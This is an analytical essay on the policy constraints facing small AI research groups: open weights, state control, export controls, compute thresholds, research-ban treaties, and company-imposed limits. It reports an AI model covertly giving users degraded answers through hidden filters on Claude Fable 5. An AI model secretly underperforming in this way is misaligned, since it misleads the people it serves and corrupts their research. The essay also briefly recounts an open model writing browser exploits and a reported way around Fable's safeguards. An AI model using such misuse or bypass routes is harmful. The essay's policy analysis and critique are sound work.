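Apertus used more compute than Kimi K2.5, yet Kimi is much more capable. The Swiss team behind Apertus released its model four months earlier and had different aims, including covering more than a thousand languages and respecting website owners' wishes. Apertus also uses all its weights for every token, whereas Kimi uses only a small part of its network. And Moonshot, Kimi's developer, put far more effort into training its model to reason and use software. So more public chips alone would not produce a public model as capable as Kimi. The team would also need experienced engineers, whom companies hire away.

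Public funders have so far interfered little with the content of these models. They mostly influence timing and topics, since they decide who gets the machine, for how long and for what stated purpose. A group with its own eight chips has more freedom but can't train anything on this scale.

### Konwinski's research commons

Konwinski wants to build a commons, a more ambitious plan than separate national programmes. On 30 June 2026 his Laude Institute brought researchers and company leaders together in San Francisco to discuss how to keep AI research open. *The AI frontier is closing* (Heath, 2026) reports that they worried throughout the day about talent, chips and data collecting in a few closed laboratories. Konwinski published his proposal the next day and wrote that the participants had resolved to build such a commons.

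Konwinski proposes an institution, or a group of them, that would give leading scientists from many universities operational support, access to the strongest existing models, and enough computing power to work at the frontier. Governments, philanthropists and companies would contribute. He accepts that it could never match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes that relative scarcity would lead its researchers to new model designs and safety methods that richer laboratories overlook. He also wants scientists to be able to turn their discoveries into companies.

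DeepSeek's engineering and the Muon contest suggest that scarcity has had this effect before. But Konwinski gives no budget for his proposal, and the $2.6 billion that Congress declined to spend on the NAIRR over six years would pay for roughly one frontier model at his own estimate of costs. He also doesn't say who would choose between a hundred teams that all want the whole machine, or how the commons would respond if a company supplying its chips or models objected to a project. Having several kinds of funder would help, because no single funder could close the commons by leaving. Keeping staff would still be a problem, because companies would try to hire the commons' best researchers.

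### Monopoly and racing

Arguments for openness usually start with a concern about concentrated power. When Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, he argued that the best protection against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible, so that no small group could dominate the rest. Bostrom, who defined openness as the prompt publication of code, algorithms and ideas, agreed that it would make a monopoly less likely, but he worried about its effect on a race to build superintelligence.

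If every laboratory knows the same methods, the leader's advantage shrinks. Bostrom imagined a team that has finished a very powerful system but needs six more months to make it safe. A team with a two-year lead can take those months. If its rivals are only weeks behind, it has to choose between finishing the safety work and staying ahead, and with enough competitors at least one will probably go ahead without finishing that work. A developer with a long lead can also use safety measures that make its system slower, at least for a while, but one in a close race may lose by using them.

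By Raschka's figures, if a company stopped for six months, an open model would match the company's current public model after about three. That supports Bostrom's argument, but closed competitors may matter more. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models of similar strength in 2026, so each would face pressure to keep going even if nobody published weights. Open models add to the race mainly by making it harder for those four to slow down together, because they would also have to persuade Moonshot and its rivals to slow down too.

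Bostrom also saw that openness might not help small groups. If ideas are free and chips are expensive, whoever can buy the most chips gains the most from the ideas. Openness favours small groups when chips are plentiful and a final insight is missing, because anyone can add that insight to what others have published. He did not know in 2017 whether chips or insights would be scarce, but so far it has been chips. FlashAttention and Muon were free to everyone, and the companies with the largest data centres saved the most money by using them. Published weights differ from published ideas in this respect, because they contain the results of computing that someone else has already paid for.

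Some kinds of openness are less likely to speed up a race. Bostrom favoured openness about safety methods and a developer's goals, and wanted outsiders to help with safety work and supervise an organisation's plans. A laboratory could do all this without releasing its best model.

### Misuse of open weights

Releasing weights also removes the developer's control over who uses them. A company that runs a closed model can watch for suspicious requests and cut off a customer. Someone who has downloaded a model can use it privately however they like, and can undo much of its safety training with modest further training.

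Computer security provides the clearest evidence. When programmers fix a flaw in the Firefox browser, the new code becomes public before most users receive the update, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. In a report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers gave such fixes to GLM-5.3, Zhipu's open model. It produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each, and a criminal could use it the same way without any company noticing.

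Defenders of open models reply that the delay gives people time to prepare. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that open models trail by six to seven months in hacking skills, compared with an average of four months in general ability. Software companies can use closed models during those months to find and fix flaws in their products. This works for browsers that update themselves, but less well for hospital equipment or factory controls that nobody has updated for years. A fixed delay also gives no protection against a threat that has no fix, such as a new pathogen.

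In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that critics should measure how much an open model adds to what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and closed models. They found that most studies of misuse had not done so. Their standard is sensible, but the amount a model adds changes as models improve. In 2024 an open model might have added little to a web search, while the Firefox attacks would have taken a skilled person much longer without a model.

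Another reply is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Alibaba says it removed data that would have made Qwen4-Max better at attacking computers and kept data on defence. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), EleutherAI and the British government's AI Security Institute filtered material related to biological weapons out of the text they used to train models of 6.9 billion parameters. The models still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such material, and did about as well as before on unrelated subjects. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and nobody has shown that the method works as well for the largest models.

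The filtering experiment required training models from scratch with full control of the data, so no group could have done it with Llama or Qwen weights. A company with a commercial model had less reason to publish the negative results. EleutherAI began by trying to copy GPT-3 but failed to match it. Five years later, it was working with a government on one of the main objections to open models, using models about a twenty-fifth the size of GPT-3.

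## State control of AI developers, 2014 to 2026

A state can collaborate with a small laboratory, as the British government did with EleutherAI, but it can also take one over. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expected governments to monitor the leading projects, and perhaps take ownership or direct command of them, once respected scientists believed that AI far more capable than people might be close. Intelligence agencies could track the leading project by watching the few best-funded ones. Stopping all such work would take much wider surveillance, because AI research needed only a personal computer, and some of the theory only pen and paper.

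Carrigan, in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, calls these expectations politically naive, because Bostrom seemed to assume that technology firms had no ties to the security services. But Bostrom was right that governments would find it much easier to control a few large developers than thousands of small groups. State control has mostly affected small groups through the companies they buy from.

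### The case for a state project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted what Bostrom had raised as a possibility. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he wrote that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build superintelligence. He argued that a start-up could not protect its weights from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive or nonprofit board should command what would amount to the most powerful weapon in the world. He added that someone would have to decide, perhaps within days, whether to delay a training run by three months for safety while a rival caught up. He trusted an elected government's chain of command more than a company's, although he doubted that the government would be especially competent.

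Aschenbrenner thought the army might employ AI researchers directly, but he considered it more likely that the companies would merge more or less voluntarily and work for the Defense Department, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, under constant monitoring and with less freedom to leave. He dismissed proposals for a public cloud for academics as a "category error" because they were far too small for the problem he had in mind. He thought private companies could develop civilian uses once the danger had passed.

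*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines how an American project to build superintelligence might work. The brothers, who run the security consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including laboratory staff, former intelligence officers and data centre builders. They concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories, and that faster American research might therefore help China first. Some researchers said their own managers resisted better security.

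Most of the energy, defence and security specialists the brothers spoke to still did not think the government could run the project day to day. The brothers therefore proposed a public-private partnership, with the Energy Department supervising security and control. Cost was another reason for a partnership. The hyperscalers expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the federal discretionary budget, and investors would keep paying if they received a share of the profits from any model that was safe to sell. The brothers acknowledged that only the largest laboratories might be able to take part. They wanted universities and testing specialists to help, but under security rules that would leave those groups little control over what they published.

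### The case against one

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. If superintelligence would let its owner defeat any other state, China would have good reason to attack an American project before it finished. The pressure to hurry would also raise the risk of losing control of the system, which would be as dangerous as losing the race. If the project succeeded, the few people who controlled it would have so much power at home that American democracy might not survive.

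They think the two states face a trust dilemma and not the better-known prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each state values the outcome at 4 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 3 if it races alone and 0 if only the other races. If p is the probability that the other side holds back, then:

value of holding back = 4p

value of racing = 3p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 2p

Holding back is the better choice whenever p, the probability that the other side also holds back, is above one half. Inspections that make each side reasonably confident that the other is holding back could therefore prevent a race. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone might be worth 5. The expected payoff from racing would then be 1 + 4p, which is always more than the 4p from holding back, so each side would do better to race even if it trusted the other.

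The argument depends on inspectors being able to distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI. Katzke and Futerman believed inspectors could, because such a project would be separate from the rest of the economy. That looks doubtful in 2026, when the leading AI companies sell their models to the public and use the same kinds of chips for customers and research.

Hendrycks, Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Wang (the head of an AI data company) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a government project would provoke an attack. Satellites could easily find a large compound in the desert, they write, and China would not wait quietly for it to succeed. They expect a stalemate like the nuclear one, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that feared a rival's project would begin by spying on it. It could then covertly sabotage the training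 through bribed insiders or hackers, then openly attack the cooling or power supply, and as a last resort use missiles. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one, and would not keep out hackers. If every state knows this, they reason, none should try to get far ahead.

This kind of deterrence works only against projects that rivals can see, so it would be much weaker if the decisive step were a new algorithm developed on a few chips. It does not directly threaten small groups, but a second part of the strategy could affect them greatly. To keep terrorists from getting dangerous AI, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track every high-end chip, perhaps through location checks built into the chips, and to keep the weights of the strongest models secret. They reject the continued open release of advanced American weights. Without such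 releases, a university group that studies these weights would need a developer's permission.

Other critics doubted that a government takeover was likely. Armies need electricity, steel, jet engines and computers, but governments buy most of these from private industry and keep only the last steps of weapon-making secret. Nuclear weapons are an exception. If a general AI model is more like electricity, an army can buy access to it and protect its own data and plans. The comparison's weakness is that someone who steals a model's weights gets nearly the whole product, while electricity is only one input to a weapon. Large clusters of chips are also hard to build and easy to spot, as uranium enrichment plants were.

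The essay *Against Aschenbrenner* objects on different grounds, arguing that describing AI as a matter of national survival helps create the race Aschenbrenner says he is only predicting. Neither the United States nor China had taken ownership of a leading laboratory by December 2026, though his forecast still has time to come true. Both had, however, told private laboratories what they could sell and to whom.

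### Controls on chips

The first major American controls applied to China as a whole rather than to particular laboratories. From October 2022, exporters needed a licence to send China Nvidia's A100 chip or anything more powerful. A year later the Commerce Department extended the rules to the RTX 4090, a gaming card that many small groups used for AI, and Nvidia designed a slightly slower version for Chinese customers. A company the size of Alibaba could rent better chips abroad or design its own, but a Chinese university group had fewer ways around the rules, and officials in Washington were probably not thinking about such groups.

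The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended licensing to most of the world. It would have let a foreign buyer order the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without counting against its country's quota, enough for nearly any independent group. It would also have controlled the weights of the largest closed models, but not published weights. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed several possible replacements, including stricter rules with no exception for small orders, under which a foreign laboratory ordering sixteen chips would have needed much the same paperwork as a company ordering sixteen thousand.

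In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, a better chip than the H100, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government. Each change in the export rules left Chinese groups unsure which chips they could buy the following year.

### Laws that count operations

Most laws on frontier models set a threshold for the number of operations used in training, because a developer can calculate that number before training begins and a regulator can roughly check it from the number of chips and how long they ran. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about any training run above 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of safety tests. It set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

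Under the European Union's AI Act, officials presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", and its developer has to test it for serious dangers, protect the weights and report incidents. The European Commission also treats 10²³ operations as a rough sign that a model is general enough for the law's basic duties, which include a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Developers who release a model under a genuinely free licence can skip some of the technical paperwork, unless the model is above the higher threshold. The law exempts models developed and used only for scientific research, but releasing a model to the public can end that exemption.

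In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill to regulate AI developers after academics, start-ups and others said it would discourage the release of open models. A later California law, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest requirements, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027.

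At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and November's price of $2.95 an hour for an H100, these limits correspond to very different budgets:

| Training compute | Where the limit applies | Cost of renting H100s | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ operations | EU, basic duties | $0.2 million | 1 year |
| 10²⁵ operations | EU, systemic risk | $20 million | 99 years |
| 10²⁶ operations | 2023 US order, California, New York | $205 million | 990 years |

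None of the independent projects described earlier comes close to the American limits or reaches the higher European one. Apertus, the largest, used 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations. A group that adapts someone else's model is even less likely to be regulated, because under the Commission's guidelines it takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Kimi K2.5, that threshold would be 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 19 years on eight H100s.

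The limits are also a crude measure of danger. Kimi K2.5 took less compute than the weaker Apertus, so a European limit low enough to cover Kimi would also cover the Swiss universities that built Apertus. A limit based on test scores or hacking skill would be more accurate, but every developer would have to run the tests to learn whether the law applied. A company with a legal department could do this much more easily than Marin's staff of ten.

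In December 2025 Trump also signed an order against state AI laws. It directed White House advisers to work with Congress on a single national policy that would override those laws (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Technology companies often argue that fifty sets of rules would hurt small firms most, which is plausible for laws about hiring software or chatbots. The California and New York frontier laws, however, don't apply to small firms.

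### Chinese controls

China regulates the content that models produce for the public more closely than the size of the models. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and file their models with the Cyberspace Administration. The government had accepted filings for 302 of these services by the end of 2024. Research institutes and companies that do not offer a service to the public are exempt.

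For the assessment, a technical standard from February 2024 requires a developer to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, on subjects from political subversion to discrimination. The model has to answer acceptably at least 90% of the time. Under the same standard, companies that build on another developer's model are supposed to choose one already on file. A Chinese start-up can therefore experiment privately with a foreign open-weight model, but will find it much easier to sell a product based on Qwen or DeepSeek. Building on a large company's approved model spares the start-up much of the paperwork but makes it dependent on that company.

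The government has also tried to keep people and companies in China. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and founders to avoid travelling to the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports. DeepSeek had no outside investors, but this did not protect it from the state.

The Chinese government's control extended to Manus, a start-up that Chinese engineers had founded and then moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025 for more than $2 billion, and China's commerce ministry began reviewing the deal in January 2026. In March, the Financial Times reported that officials had barred two of the founders from leaving China. In April, the government prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. This hurt Meta, which has many other products, less than the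 founders, who lost the usual way for a small AI company to repay its investors. Other Chinese founders learned that moving their headquarters abroad might not free them from the government's control.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American government's conflict with Anthropic started over a contract. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models without restrictions. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, Anthropic refused to allow their use for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department designated the company a "supply chain risk", which effectively barred defence contractors from using its technology. OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified work in late February 2026, just after the government had acted against Anthropic.

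Anthropic sued in two federal courts. In March a judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under another law. The dispute was still going on in August, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

Anthropic could afford to refuse because most of its revenue came from other customers and it had enough money to pay for two lawsuits at once. A twelve-person company whose main customer was a defence contractor would have had the same legal rights, but perhaps only a few weeks of cash.

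### The order of 2 June

In April Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed officials to design a voluntary system for testing the most capable models. A group led by the NSA, which had tried to control cryptography research, would arrange for developers to give the government access to models up to thirty days before release (De Mooy 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The order expressly ruled out reading it as a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the new order's tasks resembled those in Biden's order, which Trump had revoked.

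Ten days later the Commerce Department used a much older power. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter that required a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. In a later lawsuit, a customer claimed that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply or face civil and criminal penalties, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

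Anthropic switched off both models for everyone but kept its older models available. It could not separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A customer's address or bank card does not prove citizenship, and a single company account may have hundreds of users.

The letter did not explain the government's concern in detail. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Anthropic, 2026), the company said it understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, mainly by asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, and said other public models could find them too. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would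 stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an interest in making the problem look small, and the government may have had information it did not share. But Anthropic also said the state should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

### Who lost access, and who got it back first

The clearest record of the directive's effect on a small company comes from Legion, an American start-up that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada. It sued the government on 23 June. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes its claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential". Plaintiffs must show irreparable harm to get a quick court order, so strong language was expected, and Legion could still use Anthropic's older models. But it had done nothing wrong, had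 no warning and could not negotiate with the Commerce Department as Anthropic could.

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the partners were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, the model Legion used. The controls on both models ended on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, and customers regained access the next day. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick attributed the change to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands.

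The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's business survived it easily. A longer interruption based on nationality would hit universities hard, because most full-time graduate students in computer science at American universities are foreign nationals. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal checks on users' nationality. A large company could assign these checks to its existing compliance department. A professor with six students would have to find out which of them could legally use a tool in the shared code, and might reasonably decide to stop using it.

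### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce had sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that one company now needs a licence for something other companies may still do without one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the legal basis was uncertain. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But the rule covers the release of technology or source code, and someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer without ever seeing the weights.

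The department had taken a different position in 2009, 2011 and 2014, when it advised that using software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. The letter also applied to foreigners from every country, although it relied on a rule about military intelligence agencies in particular countries, such as China and Russia.

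Commerce could argue that access to a model amounts to release, because a user who asks enough questions can train a copy on the answers. But the export rules for foreign nationals inside the country don't cover object code, even though engineers can work out much of a program's source code from it. The government withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, long before a court could settle the question. It had likewise dropped its case against *The Progressive* and changed the encryption rules before a higher court could make a final ruling.

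Mayer Brown's lawyers think the letter, read broadly, could apply beyond Anthropic to any company that offers AI over the internet, especially one that sells tools for finding security flaws. Small companies make many of those tools. A narrower reading would limit the letter to models with unusual hacking ability, but the department did not say which reading was correct.

### GPT-5.6 and the argument about licensing

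OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead gave the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release.

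Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, calls this licensing in all but name. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) pointed out that the government had still not published its voluntary framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had seen it. In an earlier article for the center, he argued that no single step had created a licensing system, but that officials now influenced a model's standards, first users and release date. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, OpenAI had agreed to wait two weeks. Conner thought Congress should let a president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, with public disclosure and a right to go to court.

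Conner's group opposes the administration on most subjects, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also described the order as the start of involuntary approval. The best evidence against this view is that OpenAI faced no formal order and waited only twelve days. In theory, a developer can still refuse, but no large developer has publicly tested what would happen if it did.

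In early August, Trump administration officials finished a framework for the release of AI models but didn't publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy to obtain information about it. The framework concerns models that match or exceed the best existing ones, so no independent group is likely to need approval for its own model soon. Large developers took part in the talks and have some idea of what the government wants. The secrecy could still affect a small developer with a specialised model that is very good at hacking or biology, because it can't read the definition to check whether its model is covered.

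RANE warned that limits on American models could also help Chinese developers win customers abroad. A laboratory in Nairobi or São Paulo that lost access to Fable overnight would have good reason to keep a copy of Kimi's weights, even if Kimi was somewhat worse, because a letter from Washington could not disable a model running on the laboratory's own server.

### Distillation and the Chinese open models

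Washington objects that the developers of those Chinese models partly copied them through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web.

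If each of the 16 million answers had 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion, about a thousandth of the 15 trillion or so that a large model may be trained on. But even a small number of good examples can have a large effect. In 2025, DeepSeek greatly improved the reasoning of several smaller open models with only 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its R1 model. The 16 million exchanges could therefore have taught a Chinese model a good deal about programming or using software, though its developers would still have needed to train a strong model first.

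Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. An unnamed American official called it the main reason that Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several. The second view fits better with the engineering in DeepSeek's V3 and Kimi K2, much of which other laboratories have been able to check. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, an article listed by Lawfare, urges policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict models.

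Small groups also use distillation, as the Stanford researchers did when they taught LLaMA to follow instructions. Distillation is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to build competitors. Developers can make large-scale copying harder by blocking suspicious accounts, demanding proof of identity or hiding their models' reasoning, but these measures also make it harder for students to study that reasoning. A large Chinese company can pay people to open new accounts, whereas a university group will normally obey the terms.

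The American government could go further and restrict Chinese open weights, or the release of American ones. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work on open weights, but only at certain points in the process. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent Supreme Court decisions leave the federal government little room to regulate open weights. Vagle (2026) says in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections. Such protections would matter most to groups that can't afford to sue.

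Large companies could replace a banned Chinese model with one of their own or pay for a closed American one. For most independent groups, Chinese open-weight models are the most capable they can run and modify themselves. A ban would push these groups further behind the frontier than it would push Moonshot or Alibaba, which would sell to customers elsewhere.

### Treaties that would limit research

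None of these measures stops a person with a few chips from inventing a better training method and publishing it. Some people who fear that superintelligence would kill everyone want to restrict such work. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, suggest that nobody should be allowed to keep more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They also want to ban publishing research on more powerful or efficient AI methods.

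In November 2025, researchers at MIRI turned this idea into a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Countries would place any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a monitored site. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and supervise those above 10²². These limits would have banned the training of Marin, Apertus and Kimi K2.5, and required supervision for BLOOM and the first large model trained over the internet.

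A limit on training alone would gradually stop working, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same results with less compute. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, 10²⁴ operations would achieve in four and a half years what 10²⁶ achieve today. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes training more efficient or helps people avoid detection. Its proponents see this as necessary because a discovery can't be dismantled the way a data centre can.

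Under the treaty, developing and publishing Muon would probably have been a crime for Keller Jordan, even though his chips and his training run would have been legal. A 25-minute run on eight H100s in his training contest took about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, 1/2,000 of the amount that would require supervision. FlashAttention would have raised the same problem. A large company would lose far more money than an independent researcher because it could not train its next model, but it could keep selling the models it had. Many independent researchers would no longer be able to research their subject at all.

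The proponents accept such costs because they think the alternative is extinction, and someone who shared that view would probably accept them too. But Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would keep to even a halt on large projects without reliable verification, and research on a few chips would be much harder to verify, for the reason Bostrom gave in 2014. In the United States, a ban on publishing would also face the rule against prior restraint that helped Bernstein. Inspectors could find a large data centre by its power supply, but they would need informers, searches or access to private messages to find a mathematician with a laptop. They would most easily catch people who still published under their own names.

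## Who may use the strongest models, and what small teams can do with them, 2025 to 2026

A company can restrict AI research without a treaty or a law by changing what its own models will help with. On 9 June 2026, three days before the Commerce Department's letter, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with hidden limits on how much it would help people building large language models. Anthropic stopped hiding the limits within two days but kept them in place.

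### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic offered one set of weights in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a few vetted partners. Fable 5 was available to anyone, with filters for requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation. When a filter triggered, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

The system card, a 319-page document on the model's tests and safeguards, described another kind of filter, for requests about "frontier LLM development" (LLM stands for large language model). The original passage, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), gave as examples the software for the first and longest stage of training, the systems for training across many machines, and AI chip design. The safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Fable would still answer these requests, but less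 well.

Anthropic named three ways it could weaken a model's answer. It could alter the user's prompt before it reached the model. It could add a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that pushes the model's internal calculations towards a certain behaviour. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of weights to change how the model responds.

The company estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. (It also reported that fewer than 5% of Fable sessions switched to the older model, but that figure covers the visible filters.) But very few customers train large language models. Out of every 100,000 organisations, the hidden limits might have affected up to 100, and these would probably include groups like Ai2, Marin and Prime Intellect.

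Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) that it worried about speeding up AI development as a whole, though it was unsure how serious that risk was. It was particularly worried about helping other developers build systems as dangerous as its own without comparable safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and a filter would also stop people who ignored the terms.

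Hidden weakening is a particular problem for research. Suppose a doctoral student asks Fable for code that splits a training run across eight machines, and the code runs 15% slower than it should. The student can't tell whether the method is slow, the code has an ordinary bug, or Anthropic has deliberately made the answer worse. If the student blames the method and publishes, other people will pick up the mistake. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics also worried about the effect on academics who wanted to measure the model's abilities.

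### The objections and the apology

The protests began within hours. Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling" and anti-science (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted the visible filters for hacking and biology and asked why AI research could not have had the same. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned", and he suspected that Anthropic was protecting its lead. Lambert builds open models, so he had a stake in the policy, but he was right that Anthropic had treated similar requests inconsistently.

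Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, argued that the policy would concentrate power without even slowing progress at the frontier, because Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own research while hindering everyone else's.

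In *Open platforms beat power plays* (2026), Andrew Ng asked readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding people to write competing software with its tools. He added that Anthropic had benefited from open research, including the transformer, which Google Brain, the team he once led, had published freely. The Microsoft comparison leaves out Anthropic's stated fear of a catastrophe, which nobody expects from competing office software.

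Howard's objection is harder to answer. Anthropic's reasoning holds only if the company is more careful than the developers it holds back. It may be more careful than some of them, but the filter acted on the subject of a request, regardless of the sender's safeguards. A nonprofit training a modest model publicly would have received the same weakened answer as a secretive company with 100,000 chips.

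In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended part of the policy. He thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons not to help others develop frontier models, even if those reasons were partly commercial, and that its serious mistake was hiding what it did. Ng still objected after the limits became visible.

Late on 10 June, Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* includes the company's explanation for hiding the filter. People can probe a visible filter to find its limits, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden filter could be narrower, with few false alarms, and it let the company release Fable sooner. A spokesperson told Goldman to expect more harmless requests to trigger the filter once it was visible. Understanding AI's reporter had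 already set off one of the visible filters by asking "What is protein?"

Lambert credited the company with acting quickly but said it had not fully restored trust. Willison would have preferred it to drop the whole category.

### What stayed restricted

The limits still apply to Fable 5 and its successors, 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists distributed training infrastructure, AI chip design, and kernels for certain non-standard chips as restricted topics. (A kernel is a short program that does one calculation as fast as a chip allows.) In the Claude apps, Opus 5 now answers these requests instead, and users see a notice. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the cheaper Opus 5.5 has similar filters, but Opus 5 does not. So Anthropic has extended the restriction to a second line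 of models as that line has improved.

A group writing something like FlashAttention for an ordinary Nvidia chip might never notice these filters, but one writing software for DiLoCo-style training over the internet could trigger them repeatedly. The filters also check files, search results and saved notes, so a harmless question can trigger them if an open file contains code they flag. Customers pay even when a filter blocks a request before the model writes anything. Anthropic says this rule is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks.

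How much a researcher loses by using the older model depends on the task. In the June system card, Fable 5 solved 80% of the problems in SWE-bench Pro, a test of real software repairs, and Opus 4.8 solved 69%. On the hardest part of another coding test, FrontierCode, Fable scored 29.3 and Opus 13.4. The difference will matter most to small groups attempting ambitious training runs, because they have few engineers to make up for a weaker model.

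### Terms of service and vetted users

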